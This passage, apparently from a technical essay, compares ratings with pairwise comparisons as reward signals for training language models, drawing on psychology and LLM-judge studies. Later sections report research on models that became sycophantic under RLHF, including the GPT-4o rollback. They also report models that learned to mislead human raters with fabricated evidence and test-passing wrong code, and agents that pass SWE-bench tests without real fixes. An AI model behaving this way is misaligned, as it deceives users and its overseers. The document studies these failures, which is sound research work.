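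Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. Students priced the long shots $3.56 above their average value and the safe bets 7 cents below.

A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this account. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prize had no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03). Possible losses strongly affected choices but not prices. Reversals were less common in this experiment, which asked for buying prices instead of selling prices.

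Real stakes reduced the effect but did not remove it. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money, after the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. When they chose the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time, compared with 11% for the opposite reversal.

### Seeing the options together or apart

Two things changed between the students' tasks: the kind of answer they gave, and whether they saw one bet or two. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the first constant by always asking people how much they would pay. Some saw both options and others saw only one. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average amounts:

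| Options | Seen together | Seen separately |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer with more experience / better grades | $33,200 / $31,200 | $26,800 / $32,700 |
| CD player with better sound / more discs | $228 / $204 | $212 / $256 |
| The same CD players, with the usual range of sound quality given | $222 / $186 | $222 / $177 |

The more experienced programmer had written 70 programs in an obscure language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. The students knew that 4.9 was a good grade but had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot, so experience hardly affected their offers when they saw one candidate alone. Students who saw both candidates could tell that 70 was far more than 10.

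Hsee tested this explanation with two CD players. One had 0.003% distortion and held 5 discs, and the other had 0.01% distortion and held 20. When Hsee told people that distortion usually ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%, they could judge each figure on its own, and the reversal disappeared.

Hsee and colleagues found the same problem with scores when they asked students to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on an unfamiliar exam. As the applicant's exam result rose from 1,100 to 1,400, the average rating rose only from 5.1 to 5.8. When other students learned that 1,100 was the worst possible result and 1,400 the best, ratings rose from 3.0 to 8.3. Raters may therefore give answers nearly equal labels because they don't know what a good answer looks like, not because the answers are equally good. Developers could probably reduce this problem by showing raters some very good and very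 bad answers first.

Seeing both options doesn't always give a better judgement, though. In an experiment that Hsee and colleagues describe, people considered two ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. When they saw both, 75% preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour over $500 each. When they saw them one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. It isn't obvious which preference a policy should learn.

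### Ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, measured the disagreement using answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open language model. They collected a rating from 1 to 7 for each answer on its own and a choice between pairs of answers, then checked whether the ratings put each pair in the same order as the choice. The ratings and choices did not match in 59% of 500 pairs judged by people and 58% of 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5.

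This sounds worse than tossing a coin, but there were three possible verdicts, because a pair could also be a tie. Their results break down as follows:

| Result | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie under both methods | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tie in the comparisons only | 17.5% | 19.4% |

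Ties account for about three quarters of the disagreement between scores and comparisons for people, and 85% for GPT-3.5. When both methods produce a winner, the winners differ 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5.

A tie under only one method is weak evidence against premise 1. Suppose a single reward function gives two answers 5.2 and 5.4. A rater who must use whole numbers will give both a 5, but may still choose the second answer in a comparison. *TrustJudge* (2025), a paper on the reliability of model judges, counts this as an inconsistency, even though one reward function explains both judgements. Such cases were probably common here, because GPT-3.5 gave most answers a 5 or a 6.

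GPT-3.5's ties in the comparisons have a different cause, because the prompt didn't let it declare a tie. The researchers asked it to compare each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if it chose a different answer the second time. This happened for 47% of pairs. These ties show sensitivity to order, not a judgement that the answers were equal.

Opposite winners are better evidence of a real conflict, but ordinary noise also produces them. To measure that noise, Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others. They agreed 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, people's ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time, so changing the method caused about as much disagreement as changing the person. This benchmark slightly overstates the noise, because the ratings and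 comparisons each pooled three people's judgements and should be less noisy than one person's. The method probably has some effect, but much less than the 59% suggests.

The human results also can't show that individuals contradict themselves, because one group of 13 people gave the ratings and another group of 13 made the comparisons. GPT-3.5 did both, so its 38% measures self-contradiction more directly. GPT-4, tested on a small sample, had an overall mismatch of 50%, again including ties.

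In another test, raters saw both answers side by side and scored each from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 pairs, the order of these scores did not match the separate ratings, although the scale was the same. Seeing the answers together may have changed the judgement, as in Hsee's experiments, but ties and noise also inflate this figure.

The raters' explanations give some idea of what changes between scoring and comparing. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people. Neither answer contained a blank. Raters who saw each answer on its own checked it against the instructions. They gave the first a 4 and the second, which broke more of the rules, a 2. But two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second, one of them because the first was "kind of boring in comparison".

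### When the evaluation favours one kind of training

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, both models picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and people judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people compared the answers directly, the model trained on comparisons won 45.1% of the time and the model trained on ratings won 39.2%. When people rated the answers separately, the model trained on ratings led by only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance.

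The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5 was the judge and the reward models used a different network:

| Evaluation | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 47.7% | 42.0% |
| Comparisons | 43.9% | 47.3% |

This probably happens because ratings and comparisons give different weights to the same features. If ratings mostly reward following instructions and comparisons mostly reward being interesting, each reward model will learn to pick answers with the feature its own method rewards, and an evaluation that uses the same method will favour those answers. The loss function is not the cause, because each reward model still did better under its own kind of evaluation after the ratings were converted into comparisons and both models were trained in the same way.

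A test of whether comparisons can replace labels may favour the policy trained on comparisons if it asks people to compare that policy's answers with those of the policy trained on labels. A fairer test would use a standard independent of both labels and comparisons, such as a measured reward.

### Irrelevant differences

Comparing two answers makes any difference between them easier to notice, including differences that shouldn't count. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, studied this with four open Llama and Qwen models as judges. They recorded which of two chatbot answers each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. The rewritten answer won 35% of the time when the judge compared the two answers, but only 9% when it scored each one separately on a scale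 of 1 to 7.

Ties probably explain part of this gap. A rewritten answer counts as flipping the verdict only if it wins, not if it ties. If the researchers rounded the scores to whole numbers, as the many exact ties in their results suggest, the losing answer starts at least one point behind and has to gain at least two. In a comparison, a slight improvement can be enough. The experiment also has no neutral rewrite as a control, so some of the 35% may be close pairs that any rewording would have flipped.

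Their other experiment avoids these problems. They adapted 400 prompts so that each had three formatting rules that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs, and told the judges to consider only the formatting. When both answers followed every rule and differed only in style, scoring them separately produced ties in 85% to 93% of pairs. Comparing them produced ties in only 2% to 7%, although the judges could declare a tie and a tie was the correct verdict.

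In the next test, each pair contained one answer that followed all the rules and one that broke some of them. Scoring and comparison both generally identified the better answer. But when the worse answer sounded more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules. The accuracy of the scores hardly changed. Ties counted as mistakes, so scoring did not do better just by producing them.

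### Unstable winners

A judge's choice can also change when the answers stay the same. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave 29 pairs of answers to two small OpenAI models. Each model compared every pair 50 times, with the order randomised, and scored every answer 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the comparisons differed from the most common verdict for that pair. The average gap between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice amplifies differences in quality that don't exist.

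This "flip rate" isn't comparable with the one in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment. It counts every departure from the most common verdict, including ties. With three possible verdicts, it can exceed 50%, and it reached 56% for one question. It measures how repeatable the verdicts are, not how often they are right.

The small score gaps are also weak evidence that the answers were equally good. The average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room to score a better answer higher. Yagubyan found no significant difference in scores, but the test compared GPT-4o-mini's answers as a group with GPT-4o's, so it could miss clear differences on individual questions if each model won half of them.

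The verdicts were very stable on 14 of the 29 questions, with an average flip rate of 2.9%. Even if those 14 questions accounted for all the differences in scores, their average gap would be only about 0.4 points for one judge and 0.75 for the other. The judges apparently detected a consistent difference between some answers they scored almost equally, although it may have been one of style.

The Bradley–Terry model also predicts some instability for answers of similar quality, so instability does not necessarily mean that the judge is faulty. A single verdict is still risky. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 comparisons to match the 50-comparison verdict 95% of the time.

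### Real differences that scores miss

Comparisons can do better than scores when the answers really differ. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, but declared a tie in only 3.9% when it compared the same pairs directly.

In about 87% of the pairs with equal scores (3,662 pairs), one answer was better according to the reference measure that the paper treats as the truth. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. In the formatting experiment, by contrast, the tied answers really were equal. Judging whether a high rate of ties is a strength or a weakness therefore requires an independent measure of quality.

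Other judges bunch their scores too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that on a scale of 1 to 10, the better answers often scored above 8 and the worse ones only slightly lower. The scores also varied when the researchers repeated the scoring with different random seeds, with at least one in five differing from the judge's most frequent score for that answer.

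*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested scoring and pairwise comparison against the same reference labels and found neither consistently better. Many models gave every reply the same score, so their scores agreed with the labels no better than chance. But when scores varied, they could be more accurate than comparisons. For one measure of coherence, Qwen 2.5 72B's agreement with the labels was 0.353 using scores and 0.245 using comparisons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

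Hsee's explanation fits much of this evidence. A judge can check one answer against formatting rules without seeing another, so a comparison adds little and may let style distract the judge. Without such rules, a judge may not know whether an answer deserves an 8 or a 9, and seeing another answer helps.

### How these errors affect training

Random errors do less harm to a policy than consistent ones. Suppose two answers are equally good. If a judge picks each half the time, a Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal rewards, and the unstable verdicts only mean the developer needs more data. But if the judge picks the more assertive answer 80% of the time, the fit makes its reward higher by $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that produces both answers equally often, the trained policy will give the assertive answer 80% of the time. More comparisons from the same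 judge won't correct this. If the judge had instead given the two answers equal scores, training on those scores would have left the policy unchanged.

Scoring can lead to the opposite error, where a real difference is missed. If the true rewards are 9 and 9.4 but the judge gives both answers a 9 every time, training will treat them as equal, although the best policy would choose the second 60% of the time. Averaging repeated scores helps only if the scores vary in a way that reflects the difference. If the judge gives the second answer a 10 in 40% of attempts and a 9 in the rest, the average will be 9.4, but if it always gives a 9, the average will stay at 9 however many times the scoring is repeated.

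Comparisons therefore distinguish more finely between similar answers, while scores apply a fixed standard and allow two answers to be equally good. Using comparisons to break ties in the scores would have helped with most of GPT-5's tied pairs. But for the equally good answers in the formatting experiment, the same tie-breaking would have taught the policy to sound more assertive.

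## When preferences contradict measured outcomes

Raters can compare answers consistently, and agree with one another, yet prefer answers that do badly when someone checks them. One way to model this is to suppose that raters respond to $r + b$, where $r$ is the measured reward and $b$ is the *appeal* of features that the measurement ignores, such as a confident tone. With the usual logistic link, the probability that they choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

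$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big([r(x,y_1) + b(x,y_1)] - [r(x,y_2) + b(x,y_2)]\big)$$

Premise 2 holds because the link is known, and there may be plenty of comparisons. But premise 1 fails because the labels are based on $r$ and the comparisons on $r + b$.

### A confident wrong answer

Suppose a correct answer has $r = 1$ and $b = 0$, and a confident wrong answer has $r = 0$ and $b = 2$. The totals are 1 and 2, so the wrong answer wins $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, of comparisons. If $\beta = 0.5$ and the reference policy gives each answer half the time, training on these comparisons lowers the policy's accuracy from 50% to 12%, whereas training on the measured reward raises it to 88%.

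Collecting more comparisons and taking the majority makes this error more likely. The correct answer wins a single comparison 27% of the time, a majority of 11 comparisons 5% of the time, and a majority of 101 less than once in a million times. Hiring more raters doesn't help if they share the same weakness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can have correlated biases, so checking whether they agree won't reveal the problem.

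Lowering $\beta$ makes the policy follow the comparisons more closely, and so makes it worse:

| $\beta$ | Correct answers, trained on comparisons | Correct answers, trained on measured reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 52% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 98% |

When the only problem was an unknown noise scale, a developer could fix it by trying several values of $\beta$, but here no value does better than leaving the model unchanged.

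Appeal is less harmful when it is weaker than the difference in reward. If the wrong answer had $b = 0.5$, raters would choose the correct one 62% of the time, and a policy trained with $\beta = 0.5$ would produce it 73% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 would bring that back up to 88%.

### When appeal outweighs reward

With many possible answers, the effect depends on how appeal and reward vary together. The identity that Nishimori and colleagues used for a wrong link function applies here too, with $r + b$ as the estimated reward. When $\beta$ is large, so that training changes the policy only slightly, it simplifies to

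$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Cov}(r, b)\big]$$

where the variance and covariance are over the reference policy's answers. Comparisons raise the measured reward if appealing features tend to accompany good answers, or accompany bad ones only weakly. In the two-answer example the variance is 0.25 and the covariance is −0.5, so with $\beta = 10$ the share of correct answers should fall by about 2.5 points, as it does in the table.

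Stronger training can make a policy worse even when weaker training improves it. Suppose the reference policy gives the correct answer 50% of the time, an unconvincing wrong answer ($r = 0$, $b = 0$) 45% of the time and the confident wrong answer 5% of the time. Training on comparisons with $\beta = 1$ raises the share of correct answers to 62%. Stronger training lowers that share to 54% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 15% at $\beta = 0.25$, because the policy gives the confident wrong answer more often, which was rare at first but is the one raters like best.

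Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyse this mechanism for *sycophancy*, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). They prove that a bias towards agreement in the comparisons carries over into the fitted reward even with unlimited data. To see how common the problem is, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of $N$ answers produced more agreement as $N$ grew on those questions, and less on the others.

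The 30–40% figure doesn't measure rater bias alone, because a reward model that lacked the relevant facts might score the agreeing answers higher about half the time by chance. But the second result shows that the direction of the score gap predicts what optimisation will do, whatever caused the gap.

Shapira et al. suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing with false claims, just large enough that training doesn't increase such agreement. In the two-answer example, a 1-point penalty would bring the correct answer back to 50%, which prevents the harm but is still far from 88%. The method also requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false claims during training.

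### What raters overlook

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) give some of the earliest evidence about what $b$ contains. They asked one group of people to look for ten types of error in 900 texts, such as news summaries and how-to guides, and another group to rate the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. They then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of information in the request lowered it much less.

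Raters may not care much about factual errors, but a second experiment suggests that they also often miss them. The researchers used hidden instructions to make models sound more or less assertive, and checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The paid raters found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive text. The raters reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, whereas the researchers found fewer. Ratings of quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, but this is weaker evidence of bias because good answers may sound more assertive.

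These raters gave scores rather than pairwise choices. A score can reflect an output's appeal as much as a choice can, so a developer who replaced comparisons with such ratings would still have the problem. To remove it, the developer would need labels that come from checking the outcome.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a policy trains on human judgements. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, it wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to test it. The researchers knew the correct answers and paid people more for judging accurately.

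The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using a reward model based on either Chatbot Arena users' comparisons or people's judgements of arguments. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. Raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and training signal | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
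|---|---|---|
| Reading, users' comparisons | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain the increase. The reading model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to argue more coherently for wrong answers. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test people wrote for them. One passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. Only the untrained model's program failed the rater's own tests.

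When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, so the training algorithm was not the cause. The models were small and the time limits were short, so the size of the effect may differ for other models and raters. The $r + b$ model gives each answer a fixed appeal, and these results add that training can make the policy write new answers with more appeal than any in the original data.

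### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

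The two-answer example shows how adding a useful signal could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal is $r$, the thumbs signal is $r + b$, and the developer adds them with a weight $w$ on the thumbs signal. The correct answer then scores $1 + w$ and the confident wrong one scores $2w$. The policy favours the correct answer when $w$ is below 1 and the wrong one when $w$ is above 1. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

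OpenAI says it missed the problem because its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive user data and released the update. Those data included thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so OpenAI was testing for much the same appeal that training had rewarded. The release process included no evaluation for sycophancy.

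This is the company's early assessment of several changes made at once, including changes to memory. The episode is good evidence that user approval can hide a serious fault, but weaker evidence about how much of the fault the thumbs data caused, because the assessment doesn't report an experiment that removed only that data.

### How often preferences and outcomes conflict

Later studies of sycophancy had mixed results. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people preferred and trusted models that validated them, even though the validation worsened their judgement. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than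 the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and measured how often it ended up with the correct answer after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Separately, 200 people discussed policy questions with one version each and rated it from 1 to 5:

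| Version | Correct under pressure | Result with users |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | Lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Highest average satisfaction |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | Similar to no special instructions |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | Similar to no special instructions |

Average satisfaction was 3.76 for the accurate version and 4.41 for the one without instructions. But people rated the versions on matters of opinion, so the study can't show that they would prefer a wrong answer to a right one. The accurate version may also have been less warm. When another 198 people used the models for feedback on emails, the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions.

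In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants rated a more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, some with no AI, some with the ordinary chatbot and some with the more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot was already somewhat sycophantic, but it improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no AI.

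These results are compatible. In both experiments the ordinary model already tended to agree with users, and making it more sycophantic did not raise approval. Naveed and Fain found that approval fell only when they made the model less agreeable. Training on user preferences may therefore make a blunt model more flattering without changing an agreeable one much.

The bias in existing preference data also seems fairly small on average. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating, though there were many ties. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The effect can still be large on some prompts, as in Shapira and colleagues' experiment.

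For code, preferences and tests mostly agree if people can see the result. *WebCraftBench* (2026) compared automated scores for web applications with human votes that other annotators had reviewed and corrected. The scores and votes agreed on 168 of 197 pairs. Among the 50 pairs with the largest score gaps, they disagreed once, when a person chose a polished application that crashed during its main task instead of a plainer one that worked.

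People have more trouble judging outcomes they can't see. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 changes that coding agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had accepted. Eighteen improved performance, but nine made no significant difference or made it worse. In most cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown the maintainer whether the change worked.

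### When the measurement is wrong

So far $r$ has stood for what the developer wants, but a measurement can be wrong too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that uses automated tests to check models' repairs to real software. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only a particular implementation, while others checked for features missing from the description.

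In one problem, a user wanted a diagram tool to read the type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description doesn't mention. A repair that works but names its function something else therefore fails.

Suppose a model's attempts at this problem are 1% working repairs with the required name, 49.5% working repairs with another name and 49.5% broken repairs. The tests score the first kind 1 and the others 0. Training on this reward with $\beta = 0.5$ produces a working repair 53% of the time, only slightly more than the original 50.5%, because most working repairs get the same score as broken ones. Now suppose a maintainer values every working repair at 1 and every broken one at 0, and chooses between pairs according to the Bradley–Terry model. Training on these comparisons with the same $\beta$ produces a working repair 88% of the time.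 Here, unlike in the case of the confident wrong answer, the developer should trust the preferences over the tests.

Such a test can also reward memory instead of skill. OpenAI found that several leading models could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions, which were public. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` will pass a test that an equally good programmer who hasn't seen the name would fail.

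The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. *SWE-sweep* (2026) gives similar examples of overly specific tests, including one that would reject a repair for reporting the version as 2.18.1 instead of 2.18.

Other tests are too easy to pass. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), agents can pass 5.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without fixing the reported fault. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the training reward was measured by running the programs on two simple tests, but wrong programs could still pass both.

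Tests can also leave out qualities that people are right to value. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing. The adjustment was needed because they also rejected 32% of a sample of human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. Some of the AI-written changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem, which are functional errors that the tests had missed.

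In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 31 models on whether their code worked and whether it followed instructions about matters such as style and documentation, then compared the results with ratings based on more than 800,000 user votes on coding answers. A mixture of the two scores matched the ratings better than either alone. Following instructions was the better predictor of the models' rank on everyday programming tasks, while working code was the better predictor on competition problems. A correlation across 31 models can't show why individual users voted as they did, but it suggests that a reward based only on tests would miss part of what users want.

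### Which signal to trust

Whether appeal is a bias depends on whether raters would keep their preference if they knew the outcome. A rater who chose the confident wrong answer would probably change their mind on learning that it was wrong, but one who preferred the egg recipe with advice on peeling would not change theirs on learning that both recipes set the yolk. The peeling advice counts as appeal in the $r + b$ model because the measurement ignores it, but it still makes the answer better. Clarity and tact usually do too. Validation can be a merit, as in comforting someone who is grieving, or a bias, as in agreeing with their plan to stop taking their medicine.

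When preferences contradict a measured outcome, a developer has more reason to trust the measurement if raters can't see the outcome. For example, three minutes is too short to check an argument against a long passage, and reading a change to a program doesn't show how fast it will run. Preferences deserve more trust when raters can observe the result and have the time and knowledge to judge it, especially if the measurement rejects good answers or covers only part of the task. The same person can be reliable about one quality and not another, so a maintainer may judge a program's readability well but its speed poorly.

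The signal also has to stay accurate as the policy learns to exploit it. Before training, Wen and colleagues' two simple tests predicted people's judgements of programs almost as well as one person's judgements predicted another's, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63. After the model was trained on these tests, people accepted its wrong programs 48% of the time.

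## Testing the assumption and using both signals

A developer who has both labels and comparisons for the same answers can check whether one reward function could have produced both. Even if one did, some comparisons will contradict the labels, because raters sometimes choose the worse answer. The Bradley–Terry model predicts how often this should happen, so the developer can check whether contradictions are more frequent than predicted.

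### A test on doubly labelled pairs

The test uses pairs in which both answers have a label and a rater has also compared them. It works as follows:

1. Fit one noise scale $\tau$ to all the pairs, choosing the value that makes the recorded choices most probable if the reward gap is the label gap divided by $\tau$.
2. For each pair with label gap $\Delta$, calculate the chance that the comparison contradicts the labels, $\sigma(-|\Delta|/\tau)$.
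3. Sort the pairs into groups, for example by label gap, and compare the predicted number of contradictions in each group with the actual number.

Suppose 400 pairs have a label gap of 1 after dividing by $\tau$. Under the model, the comparisons should contradict the labels in about 27% of these pairs, or 108, with a standard error of $\sqrt{400 \times 0.27 \times 0.73}$, or about 9. If they contradict the labels in 45% of the pairs, or 180, the count is about eight standard errors higher than expected.

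The pairs used to fit $\tau$ need a range of gaps. If they all had the same gap, fitting would set $\tau$ to match the observed contradiction rate of 45%, and the test could never fail. A measured reward that can only be 0 or 1 has this problem, because its only nonzero gap is 1. The developer can still run the test by grouping such pairs by other features, since a single $\tau$ predicts the same contradiction rate in every group.

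Raw agreement rates can mislead if one ignores the rating gaps between the items compared. In an experiment in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), the majority choice matched the reference ratings for every pair, partly because many pairs had large rating gaps. At a gap of 4 fitted units, the model predicts contradictions in only 2% of single comparisons, so perfect agreement on such pairs is little evidence of agreement on closer ones. The high disagreement rates that Bansal and colleagues found are also hard to interpret, because many of their answers had nearly equal scores.

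#### Noise in the labels

Noisy labels can cause extra contradictions even when premise 1 holds. Suppose the true gaps vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and label errors add noise of the same size. Pairs with a measured gap of 1 then have an average true gap of only 0.5, because large measured gaps are often partly noise. If the developer took $\tau$ from other pairs with accurate labels, the expected contradiction rate is about 39% instead of 27%. The observed 45% is then only 2.6 standard errors above the expected rate.

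If all the labels are equally noisy, fitting $\tau$ to them accounts for most of this effect. Fitting $\tau$ doesn't help when labels are noisier for some kinds of answer than for others. A better solution is to get a second, independent label for each answer. The developer can select pairs by their first labels and use the second labels to estimate the average true gap, which would be 0.5 in this example. Repeating a faulty software test won't help, because it will usually give the same wrong result.

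#### Finding the cause

To find out why there are too many contradictions, the developer can repeat the test separately for different kinds of pair. Suppose the answer with the lower label sounds more confident in 200 of the 400 pairs, and the two answers sound equally confident in the rest. If the contradiction rate is 63% in the first group and 27% in the second, tone accounts for the whole excess. In the $r + b$ model, the confident tone adds about 1.5 points of appeal.

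Careless mistakes by raters move the contradiction rate towards 50% but not past it. If the labels are accurate, a rate clearly above 50%, such as the 63%, means that raters systematically prefer the answers with lower labels.

Length can be tested in the same way as tone, but topic can't favour one answer directly because both answers in a pair share it. A rate near 50% on medical questions might mean that raters are guessing, while a rate well above 50% would suggest that something else, such as tone, influences them more on that topic.

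A developer who checks 20 features at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm, so it is safer to search for causes in half the pairs and confirm them in the other half. Tone might also only be correlated with the real cause. Rewriting an answer to change only its tone, as Tripathi and colleagues did, tests this directly.

The order of the questions also matters, because people may adjust one judgement to fit another. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, raters first chose between two recordings. The software locked that choice before they judged the same recordings on six separate qualities. Raters could not then revise their overall choice, but they could still adjust the later judgements to justify it.

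#### When the labels and comparisons cover different answers

Researchers who study consumer choices often need to know whether two surveys measure the same preferences with different amounts of noise. They use a likelihood-ratio test, which also works when the labels and comparisons come from different answers. The developer describes each answer by a few features and fits two models. The restricted model uses the same feature weights for both signals, apart from the noise scale, while the unrestricted model lets every weight differ. The test statistic is

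$$LR = -2\,(LL_R - LL_U)$$

where $LL_R$ and $LL_U$ are the log-likelihoods of the two models. If the preferences are the same, it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter in the unrestricted model.

Suppose the features are correctness, length and confidence. The unrestricted model has six weights and the restricted model has three weights and a scale, so the test has two degrees of freedom. A statistic of 18 or more would occur by chance about once in 8,000 tests. The test can only detect differences in the features the developer included.

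*Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* describes this test as a way to check whether people's preferences stay stable during a long survey. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?*, found that changing how a travel survey displayed the options' names did not significantly change the fitted weights. By contrast, *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* found that preferences differed between South Africa and Zimbabwe, with a statistic of 44.47. The researchers could not then test for a difference in scale, so they modelled the two countries separately.

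### Checking the percentages and looking for cycles

Too many contradictions could also mean that the link function is wrong. How the contradiction rate varies across gaps helps to distinguish a wrong link function from a different reward function. The table shows the expected rates if $\tau$ is known.

| Label gap | Shared reward, Bradley–Terry | Raters misclick 10% of the time | Worse answer has 1.5 points of appeal |
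|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 32% | 62% |
| 2 | 12% | 20% | 38% |
| 4 | 2% | 11% | 8% |

With misclicks, the rate never falls below 10%, however large the gap. Appeal mostly affects the closer pairs and can push the rate above 50%.

A developer without labels can still check the link function on comparisons that the reward model has not seen. Among pairs where the model gives one answer an 80% chance of winning, that answer should win about 80% of the time. But passing this check is not evidence for premise 1, because a reward model that has learned $r + b$ perfectly will also predict raters' choices perfectly.

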